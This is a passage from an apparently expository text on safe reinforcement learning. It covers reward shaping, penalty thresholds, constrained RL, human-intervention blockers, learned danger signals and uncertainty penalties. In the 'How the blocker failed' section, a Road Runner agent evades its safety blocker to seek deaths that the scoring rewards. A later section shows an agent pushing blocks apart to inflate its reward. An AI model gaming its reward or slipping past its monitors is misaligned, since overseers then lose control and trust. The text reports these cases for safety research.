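A fear penalty changes the agent's objective, and some added rewards provably don't. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described these in 1999 under the name of potential-based reward shaping. The designer gives every state a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each step from s to s′. Over an episode, the sum begins −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂), and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), provided that the final state has potential 0. The starting state doesn't depend on the policy. Every policy's return from that state therefore shifts by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse: for any added reward without this form, there is some environment in which it changes the optimal policy.

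A designer could turn the fear penalty into a potential by setting Φ(s) = −λD(s), where D is the danger predictor's output. With λ = 40 and γ = 0.99, an agent that moves from a safe state, where D = 0, into one where D = 0.8 receives a penalty of 0.99 × 32 = 31.68. If it moves back to safety on the next step, it receives a bonus of 32, which is worth 31.68 after discounting, so the net penalty for the detour is zero. Intrinsic fear subtracts 32 for the same entry and gives no later bonus. The potential-based version gives the bonus even if the agent leaves the danger zone by dying, because the final state has potential 0.

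A potential-based warning would therefore leave the parcel robot on the short route, whereas a fear penalty can move it to the long one. The penalty is meant to change the best policy when the extrinsic reward leaves out the harm of a fall. On the hill, though, the extrinsic reward already favours staying alive, so a fear penalty can only make a correct objective slightly wrong. Lipton and colleagues attribute the fast learning in Freeway to reward shaping, but they didn't test a potential-based version. Testing one would show whether the agent needed an altered objective or only earlier information about the cars.

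### The smallest penalty that prevents a disaster

Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, worked out how large a penalty must be for the best policy to avoid disaster altogether. They call a state irrecoverable if it is not itself a disaster but every possible sequence of actions from it leads to one. Their example is a car approaching a pedestrian too fast to stop in time. This definition is stricter than that of a danger state, since a robot standing still at the top of the stairs is in a danger state but can walk away.

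The designer lists the unsafe states but doesn't need to know which states are irrecoverable. The main assumption is that an agent in an irrecoverable state will reach an unsafe state within H steps, whatever it does. The environment is also assumed to be deterministic, so each action in a given state has exactly one possible outcome. Once the agent reaches an unsafe state, it stays there forever and receives −C at every step.

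To find the threshold for C, compare the best possible outcome of a mistake with the worst possible outcome of a safe action. After a mistake, the agent can at best collect the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then −C forever, which is worth

( r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H ) / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can always remain safe, and at worst it collects the minimum reward r_min forever, which is worth r_min/(1 − γ). The mistake is worse whenever r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H < r_min. Solving for C gives

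C > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max,

which is the condition in their Lemma 3.1. (Their assumption counts the H steps from the state after the mistake, while the proof counts from the mistake itself. The difference is one step, which at H = 10 moves the threshold from 0.106 to 0.117 in the example below.)

For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the condition becomes C > 1/0.99^H − 1. The last column gives the equivalent single penalty at the moment of failure, C/(1 − γ).

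| Steps from mistake to disaster (H) | Minimum cost per step (C) | Equivalent single penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 500 | 151 | 15,120 |

The threshold grows exponentially because the agent discounts the later disaster but receives the reward for the mistake immediately. It is much lower when the discount factor is closer to 1; at γ = 0.999, a delay of 500 steps requires a C of only about 0.65. The threshold also depends on the range of the rewards. If they run from −1 to 0, as when a robot receives a negative reward for every second it takes, the threshold at H = 10 rises from 0.11 to 1.11, because crashing ends the episode and so avoids further losses.

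Thomas and colleagues estimate r_min and r_max from the data collected so far and recompute C during training. They used γ = 0.99 and H = 10 throughout. Their four simulated robots had to move forward without falling over or, in one case, without touching the ground with the head. When they fixed C by hand instead, larger values led to substantially fewer safety violations but slower gains in reward. In theory, nothing should change once C is above the threshold, so either the smaller values were below it or the size of the penalty also affects how an agent behaves during learning. SAGE, a driving system, sets its penalty using a similar threshold.

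### Larger penalties and the design of the reward

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) reached a matching result from control theory, using a different problem setup. They apply a single penalty p at the moment of failure and prove that a finite threshold p* exists. Above it, every optimal policy of the penalised problem avoids failure from any state where that is possible, and earns as much as any policy that never fails. For rewards between 0 and 1, their formula gives exactly 1 more than the single penalties in the table, because their agent may still collect one reward in the step where it fails.

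In this theory, a penalty above the threshold can be as large as the designer likes without hurting performance, since the optimal policy never fails and so never incurs it. A fear factor λ doesn't have this property, because the fear penalty also applies to danger states that the agent can visit and leave unharmed. Raising λ increases the penalty for every such visit, even for a policy that would never have an accident.

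Massiani and colleagues also show how much the threshold depends on the rest of the reward. In one example, a simulated satellite must stay a certain distance from a planet without crashing or drifting out of radio range. If it is rewarded only for being at rest at its target, any penalty above zero is enough. Rewarding it for being near the right distance at any speed raises the penalty needed to 111, because a satellite on its way to a crash also collects that reward. Replacing that reward with deductions for high speed and thruster use raises the penalty needed to 136. The agent in these examples is very short-sighted (γ = 0.6), which inflates the figures, but a designer can often improve safety more by fixing the reward than by increasing the penalty.

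They recommend penalising the earliest point at which failure has become unavoidable, because discounting shrinks a penalty that is delayed until the crash. This advice seems to conflict with the Cart-Pole results, where a short fear radius was not enough even though it marked mainly the moves on which the pole could no longer be saved. A large enough penalty on those moves would have sufficed if the DQN's values had been exact. They were not, which is probably why it needed more warning.

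The main limitation of threshold penalties is that they correct an agent's incentives but can't guarantee that the agent learns the values those incentives imply. Massiani and colleagues assume exact value functions, bounded rewards, deterministic dynamics and an upper limit on the time between failure becoming unavoidable and failure occurring. They state that their analysis no longer holds when a neural network approximates the values, and they leave open whether any finite penalty is enough in that case. In Adventure Seeker, for example, the DQN walked off the hill even though the best policy was safe with no penalty at all.

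### What noise changes

Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to environments where chance affects the outcome. They call an action p-irrecoverable if the probability of an eventual disaster is at least p even under the best later behaviour, and p-safe otherwise. They also assume that a p-irrecoverable action leads to disaster within H steps with probability at least q. For rewards between 0 and 1, the extension requires

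C · (qγ^H − p) > 1 − qγ^H.

The right-hand side is positive, so a positive C can satisfy this only if qγ^H is greater than p. But the paper notes that q can't exceed p, and γ^H is less than 1. No penalty of any size meets the condition, so the extension doesn't work as written.

The argument fails because it uses one number, p, for both kinds of action, which leaves no gap between the riskiest safe action and the least risky mistake. Using separate numbers fixes this. Suppose safe actions carry at most a 1% risk of eventual disaster and mistakes lead to disaster within ten steps at least half the time. With p = 0.01 and q = 0.5, the same inequality gives a threshold of about 1.24 at γ = 0.99, compared with 0.11 without noise. If the risk of the safe actions rises to 40%, the threshold rises to about 10.5, and above roughly 45% no penalty works.

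Massiani and colleagues expect their result to carry over to noisy systems if the agent can stay within a set of states where it avoids failure regardless of the noise. On the hill that set is empty, because normally distributed noise has no upper limit and so has some chance, however tiny, of pushing a player over the edge from any position. The designer must then decide how much risk is acceptable, and they show that a penalty alone is unsuitable for specifying that level of risk.

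Their demonstration uses a system with two actions. One keeps the agent where it is and earns no reward, and the other earns a reward and then causes a failure. The designer allows a discounted risk of 0.01 at γ = 0.1, and the best policy within that limit takes the risky action 10% of the time. The optimal policy always takes the risky action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, the reward and the penalty cancel, so any mixture of the two actions is optimal, including one that fails every time. No penalty therefore makes the 10% policy the only optimal one.

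### Letting the algorithm set the weight

Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the acceptable amount of risk and works out the weight from that. If J_R is the expected return, J_C the expected safety cost and d the designer's limit on that cost, a standard method is to maximise

J_R(π) − μ · ( J_C(π) − d ),

where μ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of safety cost. After each round of training the algorithm adjusts the price:

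μ ← max( 0, μ + η(J_C(π) − d) ),

where η is now a small step size. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, an agent whose episodes cost 45 on average sees the price rise by 0.2, and one whose episodes cost 15 sees it fall by 0.1. Nobody has to guess the weight in advance, although someone still has to choose the limit and the step size.

This simple rule tends to overshoot. The penalty weight keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it may be far too high by the time the agent complies. It then falls until the agent exceeds the limit again. The PID Lagrangian method, which Stooke and colleagues published in 2020, addresses this with a technique from industrial controllers. It computes the weight from the current excess over the limit, the accumulated excess, and how fast the cost is rising.

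Even a well-chosen penalty is not enough if the agent misjudges which actions are unsafe. Constrained algorithms usually train a second value function, the cost critic, to predict the safety cost that will follow from each state. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) argue in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that cost critics systematically underestimate this cost. An algorithm trying to reduce costs favours the lowest of several noisy estimates, just as DQN overestimates values, as van Hasselt and colleagues found, because it favours the highest.

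Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower estimate is 8 three times out of four and 12 otherwise, so it averages 9. The next update passes this underestimate back to earlier states. Some high-cost states then appear safe, and the agent visits them for the reward.

Gao and colleagues checked this by comparing critics' cost estimates with the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested the PID Lagrangian method and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which enforces the limit directly at each update instead of through a slowly adjusted penalty weight. The critics in both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs during training.

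### A memory of unsafe states

Their remedy, memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation (MICE), adds an intrinsic penalty to the safety cost and leaves the reward unchanged. The algorithm stores the states in which the agent recently incurred a safety cost, and applies the penalty when the agent is in a similar state. Gao and colleagues call the store a flashbulb memory, after people's vivid recall of shocking events, and cite intrinsic fear as an earlier response to forgetting.

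For each new state, the algorithm first compresses the state with a fixed random projection, which roughly preserves distances and saves computation. It then finds the ten nearest states in the memory and computes the intrinsic cost

c_I = √( Σ ξ/(l² + ξ) ),

where l is the distance to each of those neighbours and ξ is 0.001. If all ten are identical to the current state, the intrinsic cost is √10, or about 3.2. At a distance of 0.1 from all ten it is about 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is only 0.1. (The algorithm rescales these values before using them.) The learning target for the cost critic becomes

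c_E + β · c_I + γ · Q_C(s′, a′),

where c_E is the ordinary safety cost and Q_C is the cost critic's own estimate. The weight β adjusts itself. The algorithm compares the critic's estimates with the costs it observes, and raises β when the critic is too low and lowers it when the critic is too high.

Gao and colleagues tested MICE on eight simulated tasks. In four, from the Safety Gym benchmark, a simple robot or a car had to reach goals among hazards or circle an area without crossing its boundary. In the other four, robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator had to run in a straight line under a speed limit. They trained each method for 10 million steps with six random seeds and a cost limit of 25.

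The MICE results are learning curves, not final scores. MICE broke the limit much less often than the comparison methods on the Safety Gym tasks, with similar or higher returns. On the running tasks it stayed within the limit throughout training. It matched the compliance of Sauté and Simmer, two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward than either. Its cost estimates were also closer to the true values. A limit of 25 permits some safety cost in every episode, so staying within it doesn't mean that nothing unsafe happened.

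In one of their checks, replacing the intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15 lowered returns, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. Simply making the critic more pessimistic didn't work, so the benefit seems to come from putting the extra cost in the right places. Training two cost critics and using the higher estimate reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it.

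The theoretical guarantees are weaker than the experimental results. Gao and colleagues show that the expected cost after an update is at most the limit minus the expected intrinsic cost, plus a slack term. With their settings, the slack is about 1,400 times the largest average change in expected cost that the new policy's actions produce in any state. If that change is 0.1, the slack is 140, more than five times the limit of 25.

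They also prove that the critic converges to the correct costs, but the proof covers only values stored in a table and relies on multiplying β by γⁿ at the nth update. If the critic's errors were zero, β would fall below 1% of its starting value after about 30 updates. The intrinsic cost is therefore designed to disappear, so it doesn't permanently alter the objective. But Lipton and colleagues' argument about forgetting implies that an aversion has to last as long as the agent keeps learning. MICE also refills its memory from the most recent policy, whereas the fear model's danger list keeps every disaster. Ten million steps without a relapse is good evidence for the running tasks, but it doesn't show what happens once both β and the supply of recent accidents have run down.

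Like the fear model, the memory is limited to what the agent has already experienced. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting unsafe states is too expensive in fields such as autonomous driving, and suggest filling the memory from existing datasets instead.

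## Can an agent learn to fear a danger it has never suffered?

The fear model of Lipton and colleagues and MICE both learn from the agent's own accidents, which is too late for a machine that one accident would destroy. Several research groups have therefore taken the danger signal from other sources: a driver's pulse, a supervisor's interventions, people's judgements of imagined accidents, a few dozen prepared examples, or an earlier task where accidents did no harm. These methods differ in how hard the signal is to obtain and in how many accidents the agent still has.

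### A driver's pulse

When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the extremities to the vital organs and muscles, and the pulse wave in a fingertip shrinks. McDuff and Kapoor chose the shrinking pulse wave as a warning signal because it can come before an accident. In one of their driving simulator recordings, the driver's pulse wave began to shrink before the car hit a wall.

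McDuff and Kapoor had four licensed drivers each steer a simulated car through a maze of walls and ramps for about 20 minutes while wearing an optical pulse sensor on one index finger. This produced about 100,000 video frames, each paired with a pulse amplitude between 0 and 1. They then trained a network to predict the amplitude from the frame. It predicted the lowest amplitudes, which correspond to the most stress, for scenes such as driving close to a wall or turning in a tight space.

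The learning agent was a DQN with the reward

r(total) = w · r(extrinsic) + (1 − w) · p,

where p is the predicted pulse amplitude and w is the weight of the task. (McDuff and Kapoor write λ for w, but it is not a fear factor, since a higher value means less caution.) A calm scene has a p near 1 and a frightening one has a p near 0, so strictly speaking the agent receives a bonus for calm and not a penalty for danger. It had three tasks: keeping up speed, getting far from the start, and reaching a goal. A collision ended the episode with an extrinsic reward of −10. The agent therefore still had accidents, and the purpose of the pulse signal was to help it learn from fewer of them.

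Over ten runs per setting, agents with a suitable mixture of the two rewards learned all three tasks faster than either a plain DQN or an agent with the pulse signal alone. A w of around 0.25 worked well. McDuff and Kapoor report episode length rather than collision counts, since every collision ended an episode. Episodes grew longer sooner when the pulse signal had more weight, although at the lowest values of w the car barely moved. In the distance task, episode length stayed flat because the car went further but also faster. The signal plausibly reduced collisions during learning, but the evidence is indirect.

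A positive reward at every step also encourages the agent to stay alive, whatever the camera shows. At w = 0.25, a calm step earns up to 0.75 from the pulse term, and a constant bonus of that size might lengthen episodes too. One comparison partly addresses this by replacing p with 1 − e^(−distance to the wall), which is also never negative. The agent with the pulse signal still earned more and lasted longer.

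It is less clear how well the network predicted anyone's pulse. McDuff and Kapoor used the first driver's network in the driving experiments. Its typical (root-mean-square) error on held-out frames was 0.189, which was 0.150 lower than random guessing. They don't specify how the random guesses were distributed, but if they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, always answering 0.5 would have produced an error of about 0.18, slightly better than the network. The second driver's network was far better than a constant answer. McDuff and Kapoor report similar driving results with the other drivers' networks, so the signal may have been useful mainly because it picked out walls and tight corners.

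In a further experiment, the weight of the pulse signal was 1/n in the nth episode, so the signal supplied the whole reward in the first episode and a tenth of it by the tenth. Episodes were longer than with a fixed w of 0.25. The signal may thus be most useful before the agent has any experience of its own. The experiment doesn't test whether the caution would last through long training after the signal had faded, a question that Lipton and colleagues raised about forgetting.

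### A person who steps in

A supervisor can prevent accidents as well as signal them. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person watched every frame of an Atari game, blocked any catastrophic action before it took effect, and substituted a safe one. The agent received a penalty in place of its reward, so it could learn that an action was bad by attempting it, without ever seeing the consequences.

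Meanwhile the system stored each state and proposed action, with a label for whether the person had blocked it. Saunders and colleagues trained a blocker on these labels, and it replaced the person for the rest of training. They set its threshold low to catch as many catastrophes as possible, so it also blocked some safe actions.

They chose three games and declared one outcome in each to be a catastrophe:

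- In Pong, it was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen, which is harmless in the real game.
- In Space Invaders, it was shooting one's own defensive barriers.
- In Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

The agent can avoid each of these at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the game. Two of the paper's authors supervised for about 4.5 hours per game at reduced speed. The blocker then took over for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

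Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With oversight from the person and then the blocker, agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

For comparison, Saunders and colleagues trained agents that received the penalty but had no blocker after the person left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the algorithm cut all rewards to +1 or −1, which ruled out a large penalty. These agents had far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but in all three games the rate seemed to level off above zero.

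To find out why, they counted how often the Pong agent with a blocker still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. The table gives attempts per episode.

| | Learning continues | Learning switched off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent picks actions with some randomness | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Agent always takes its top-rated action | 0.079 | 0 |

Random choices did not cause the agent's attempts at catastrophic actions, since removing the randomness made the attempts more frequent. Switching off learning nearly stopped them. While training continued, the probability that the policy assigned to a catastrophic action swung between one in a billion and three in ten. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting, as Lipton and colleagues had described.

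This agent used A3C, a policy-optimisation method, so DQNs are not the only agents that can lose an aversion. The table doesn't establish the mechanism, however, because anything that makes a policy fluctuate under continued updates would produce a similar pattern, including the policy churn that Schaul and colleagues described in DQNs.

#### What the supervision costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's time as

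C = t · ρ · N,

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophic examples that the blocker needs, and ρ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to around 100,000. At that ratio, the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

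A careful agent therefore takes much more of a person's time to supervise than a reckless one, because the person waits longer for each example. Rare dangers cause the same problem. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and watching them would take a person at least a year. Saunders and colleagues say their method would not scale to such games. Their suggested remedies include agents that seek out catastrophes while the person is watching, and systems that call the person only when the agent nears a dangerous or unfamiliar region.

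#### How the blocker failed

In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it scores more than it would on the second. The first version of the blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. That position looked unlike the blocker's training examples, and the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent without oversight.

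Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data, then retrained the blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. Blocking and penalties can fail together. Here, the agent received a penalty only when the blocker fired, so a death that the blocker missed was neither prevented nor penalised, and the game's scoring then encouraged the agent to seek it.

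Later systems have applied human intervention to physical robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, a method that gives the agent a negative reward when a person takes over. The person's correction doesn't have to be close to the best action, since the agent also learns from the intervention itself. According to *UniIntervene++*, such systems generally depend on an operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and supply the correction. It proposes giving these jobs to a second learning agent and keeping the person as a backup.

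### Imagined accidents

A supervisor has to wait for the agent to get into trouble. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) avoids this wait by using an algorithm that makes up dangerous situations for a person to judge. The method, called ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), has three stages.

1. The algorithm trains a world model on recorded behaviour.
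2. It composes short sequences of states and actions, a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several classifiers learn to predict the labels. This stage repeats until the person is satisfied.
3. The agent plans its actions with the world model, using the classifiers' average prediction as its reward.

In one experiment, a good step scored 1, a neutral step 0 and an unsafe step −10. A step that the classifiers rated 80% likely to be neutral and 20% likely to be unsafe therefore scored −2, and this penalty makes the agent averse to danger.

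The algorithm composes four kinds of sequence. Some maximise disagreement among the classifiers, and some are as different as possible from those already labelled. Others have the highest predicted reward, which exposes mistakes that an agent would exploit, and others have the lowest, which collects examples of danger. In each case the algorithm maximises

J(τ) + b · log p(τ),

where J scores the sequence τ on one of these criteria, p is its probability under the world model, and b sets how realistic it has to be.

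Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST on a flat map with a goal and a trap. In training, the agent started in the lower left, far from the trap, but in the test it started in the upper right, close to the trap. Standard methods used labels only for states that the agent reached in training, so none of their labels covered the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST classified every unsafe state correctly, and its agent never entered the trap.

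The design of this test made success likely. Reddy and colleagues set b to 0, and each query was a single jump from the start to any point on the map, including points inside the trap. They describe the set-up as a sanity check in which realistic queries should not succeed. A program also replaced the human user and always gave the correct label. When training and test used the same starting point, ReQueST did no better than the standard methods and sometimes did worse.

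Unrealistic queries are harder to use when states are images. In a car-racing game, the best results came from sequences that were possible under the world model, partly because people would struggle to judge unrealistic ones. The lowest-reward queries were the most useful, because the car rarely left the road in ordinary driving.

#### The test with real people

Reddy and colleagues had trained their world model on random behaviour, which can itself cause accidents. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, instead used people both to explore and to judge. Their agent saw a three-dimensional arena from a first-person view and had to eat three apples, one behind a gate. The arena had no walls, and falling off the edge ended the episode.

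Twenty contractors each explored the arena for eight hours while trying not to fall. One contractor then spent ten hours rating short clips generated by the world model, drawing a curve for each that scored every moment from −1 to 1. The curve was supposed to go negative near the edge. To choose its actions, the agent simulated 128 action sequences of 100 steps each, picked the best, carried out its first 50 actions and planned again.

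The ReQueST agent ate two of the three apples on average. An agent that moved at random ate one and fell in about half of its episodes. A conventional agent with accurate rewards ate all three, but even in the best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. It lost one point per fall. Rahtz and colleagues also tried penalties of 5 and 10, but these stopped it from learning a stable policy. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, and all of those during training were mistakes by contractors.

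Rahtz and colleagues also deleted every recording that contained a fall, retrained the world model, and collected new judgements of its clips. The agent was about as safe as before. It still stayed away from the edge because a person had marked the approach to the edge as bad.

This works only if the danger can be seen approaching. Rahtz and colleagues give the counterexample of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where a safe situation becomes unsafe almost instantly. People must also be able to recognise the danger, and enough of them must be able to explore safely, which rules out tasks such as flying a helicopter that few people can do safely.

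In a second version of the arena, the distance between two red blocks determined the conventional agent's reward, and touching a block counted as unsafe. The conventional agent pushed the blocks apart, which gave it a high reward for the rest of the episode, and it hardly ate any apples. ReQueST's agent took its rewards from the learned model, so moving the blocks didn't increase its reward, and it was the only one that could do the task. However, it bumped into the blocks in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

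Rahtz and colleagues made the setup less realistic by adding a hand-written bonus for eating an apple. Without it, the agent would have walked up to an apple and stayed there. An episode that lasted 15 seconds for a person took the agent about 15 minutes, even with 50 machines planning in parallel. The world model was also not accurate enough to test the agent's safety before it entered the real arena, which is one of the main uses a designer would want for such a model.

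### Thirty-eight examples

Sanchez and colleagues wanted an agent to learn from a few warnings, as a child learns from a parent that a stove is hot. Their 3D test used MiniWorld Sidewalk, a simulated pavement with a goal at the far end. Stepping into the street ends the episode without a penalty, and an episode lasts at most 150 steps. The test took 170 hours of people's time.

They recorded 38 sequences in which the agent approached the street within three moves, and 38 in which it moved in any other direction. A network with an external memory learned to tell the two classes apart. While the agent trained, this network compared the last three camera images with what it had stored and output the probability that the agent was repeating a dangerous approach. If this probability exceeded a threshold, the agent received a negative intrinsic reward proportional to the probability.

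The agent learned with PPO, a common policy-optimisation method. Sanchez and colleagues compared three thresholds with PPO alone and with an earlier fear signal that used one image at a time (Sanchez, Sahin and Heard, 2024). The table shows averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes.

| Agent | Episode length | Intrinsic reward per episode | Extrinsic reward per episode |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
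| PPO without fear | 115 | 0 | 0 |
| Three images, threshold 0.25 | 129 | −6.2 | 0.001 |
| Three images, threshold 0.60 | 135 | −3.6 | 0.000 |
| Three images, threshold 0.95 | 108 | −9.5 | 0.001 |
| Single image | 61 | −29.6 | 0.000 |
| Method given an optimal policy | not reported | not reported | 0.769 |

None of the agents with fear learned the task. An average of 0.001 means roughly one success in a thousand episodes. The 0.77 figure comes from earlier work by other researchers, whose method starts from an optimal policy. Sanchez and colleagues treat it as an upper limit.

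Since almost no episode ended at the goal, longer episodes mean the agent entered the street less often or later. The street carries no penalty, so any avoidance must have come from the examples. The two lower thresholds helped somewhat, lengthening episodes by 14 and 20 steps, with a spread of about 8 to 11 steps in each average. The highest threshold did not help. Episode length is a crude measure of safety, because an agent that stands still for 150 steps gets a perfect score. Sanchez and colleagues liken the low-threshold agent to a person with an anxiety disorder, and acknowledge that the low threshold kept it safer but severely limited what it could do.

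The single-image signal nearly halved the length of an episode. It penalised the agent at every step, wherever the agent was, and the table implies an average penalty of 0.49 per step. At that rate, an agent that survived all 150 steps would lose about 73 points. Reaching the goal earns at most 1, while walking into the street carries no penalty of its own and stops the others. An agent that maximised its total reward would therefore die as soon as it could. McDuff and Kapoor's signal had the opposite bias: it was never negative, so it rewarded the car for surviving.

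With three images, the average penalty was only 0.03 to 0.09 per step. Sanchez and colleagues attribute the difference to the sequences, which show whether the agent is heading for the street or just standing near it. But the three-image agent also had a threshold that removed the penalty when the match was weak, and the single-image agent apparently did not. Testing the single-image agent with a threshold would show how much the extra images contribute.

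### Instincts from an earlier task

Animals are born with some of their fears. Rats, for example, avoid a compound in carnivore urine without having to learn to. In *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks* (2021), Grbic and Risi gave an artificial agent something similar, a second network that learns about hazards in one task and then protects the agent while it learns others. In their earlier version, *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Meta-learned Instincts* (2020), an evolutionary process shaped the instinct network over many simulated lifetimes, and its weights stayed fixed within each one. The 2021 version replaces evolution with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single task, which needs much less computation.

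The instinct network receives the state and the action that the policy proposes. It outputs an action of its own and a number m between 0 and 1, and the agent carries out the blend

m · (policy's action) + (1 − m) · (instinct's action).

At m = 1 the policy has full control, and at m = 0 the instinct does. The instinct is therefore a softer kind of blocker, suited to continuous actions such as steering.

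Training has two phases before the transfer. A policy first learns to reach a goal in an arena without hazards. Grbic and Risi then freeze this policy, add 24 hazard zones, and train the instinct on the reward

(1 − 100h) · m · r · 15,

where h is 1 if the agent is in a hazard zone and 0 otherwise, and r is the progress made towards the goal in that step. Suppose r is 0.01. With the policy in full control, a safe step earns the instinct 0.15 and a step inside a hazard costs it 14.85. If the instinct takes over almost completely, with m = 0.1, the two figures shrink to 0.015 and 1.485. The instinct therefore does best by leaving the policy alone in the open and taking over near hazards.

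The formula has two odd consequences. The instinct is not penalised for a collision that happens while it has full control, because m is then 0. When the agent moves away from the goal, r is negative, so a step inside a hazard produces a positive reward. Neither seems to have mattered much in practice, probably because the frozen policy nearly always heads for the goal.

To test transfer, Grbic and Risi paired the trained instinct network with an untrained policy on two other tasks: pressing the correct button among eight hazards, and pushing a box to a target after crossing a grid of 20 hazards. In the button task, the median run had 608 collisions over roughly 65 million steps, or about one per 100,000 steps. A policy that started from scratch had far more collisions, and a policy that had practised among hazards on the first task but had no instinct network also had more. The agent with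 the instinct network moved more cautiously and scored slightly lower in the button task. In the box task, its typical score was similar to the others'.

The count of 608 leaves out collisions during the instinct's own training. Grbic and Risi assume that this training will take place in a simulator or some other setting where collisions do no harm. They also assume that hazards look the same in every task. Their agent detected hazards through dedicated sensors, separate from those for buttons, boxes and goals, so a hazard reading meant the same thing in the new task as in the old one. A task with a different kind of hazard would need a new instinct, and training it would require some agent to run into that hazard.

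## Can an agent fear what it predicts or does not understand?

An agent with a world model can avoid an action because the model predicts harm, even if it has never tried that action in that place. For example, a crash on one road can make it drive more carefully on another. The agent can also treat situations it does not understand as dangerous, which requires no examples of harm.

### Looking a few steps ahead

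For example, when a car is gaining on a lorry that has begun to slow down, the algorithm does the following for each action the car could take.

1. The world model takes in the current state and the action, and predicts the next state and the probability of a collision.
2. The policy picks an action for the predicted state, and the model predicts again. This continues for a fixed number of steps.
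3. The algorithm averages the collision probabilities along the predicted path.
4. It subtracts a multiple of that average from the value of the original action.

Suppose holding speed has a value of 10 and braking has a value of 9.5, because braking takes time. If the car holds its speed, the model predicts collision probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 over the next three steps, an average of 0.3. If it brakes, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.05 and 0, an average of 0.05. Subtracting 5 times the average from each value leaves 8.5 for holding speed and 9.25 for braking, so the car brakes.

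Predicting crashes still requires data about crashes. In *Brain-SAD*, Rong, Yin and colleagues (2026) train their world model's collision output on simulated drives, some of which ended in collisions. If those drives lack some kind of accident, the model isn't trained to give it a high score. Errors also build up because each prediction starts from the previous one, so it makes sense to predict only a short way ahead.

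### Treating disagreement as danger

A designer can detect unfamiliar situations by training several models on the same data, starting each from different random weights. Training brings the models' predictions together where data are plentiful, but the predictions tend to differ where there are no data to constrain them. Their disagreement is therefore a measure of epistemic uncertainty, the uncertainty due to lack of data.

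Suppose the parcel robot brakes near the top of the stairs, and three models predict how far from the edge it will stop. The robot has crossed the worn carpet thousands of times but has never crossed the newly polished floor.

| | Worn carpet | Polished floor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | 0.9 m | 0.2 m |
| Model 2 | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
| Model 3 | 1.1 m | 1.8 m |
| Average prediction | 1.0 m | 1.0 m |
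| Disagreement (standard deviation) | 0.08 m | 0.65 m |
| Each model's own margin of error | 0.3 m | 0.1 m |

The average prediction makes the two floors look equally safe. If the algorithm subtracts ten times the disagreement from the value of each action, the penalty for braking is 0.8 on the carpet and 6.5 on the polished floor.

The bottom row shows a different kind of uncertainty. Many world models also predict how much the outcome varies. The carpet is unevenly worn, so all three models correctly predict that the stopping point will vary by about 0.3 m, and more data won't reduce that variation. On the polished floor, each model predicts little variation, but at least two of them predict the wrong stopping point.

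Some systems use the models' own margins instead of their disagreement. In SAGE, a driving system, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, compute

fear = w · (predicted risk) + (1 − w) · (average margin of error),

where w sets the balance, and they treat the average margin as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. Brain-SAD uses the same formula. In the table, this measure would make the robot more afraid of the carpet than of the polished floor. A model's margin may well widen in unfamiliar places, but nothing in its training forces it to.

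A penalty based on disagreement can miss a danger if the models all make the same mistake. Three models with the same design and the same data might all predict that every floor grips like carpet. Their predictions for the polished floor would then agree, and the penalty would be close to zero.

### When novelty should attract and when it should repel

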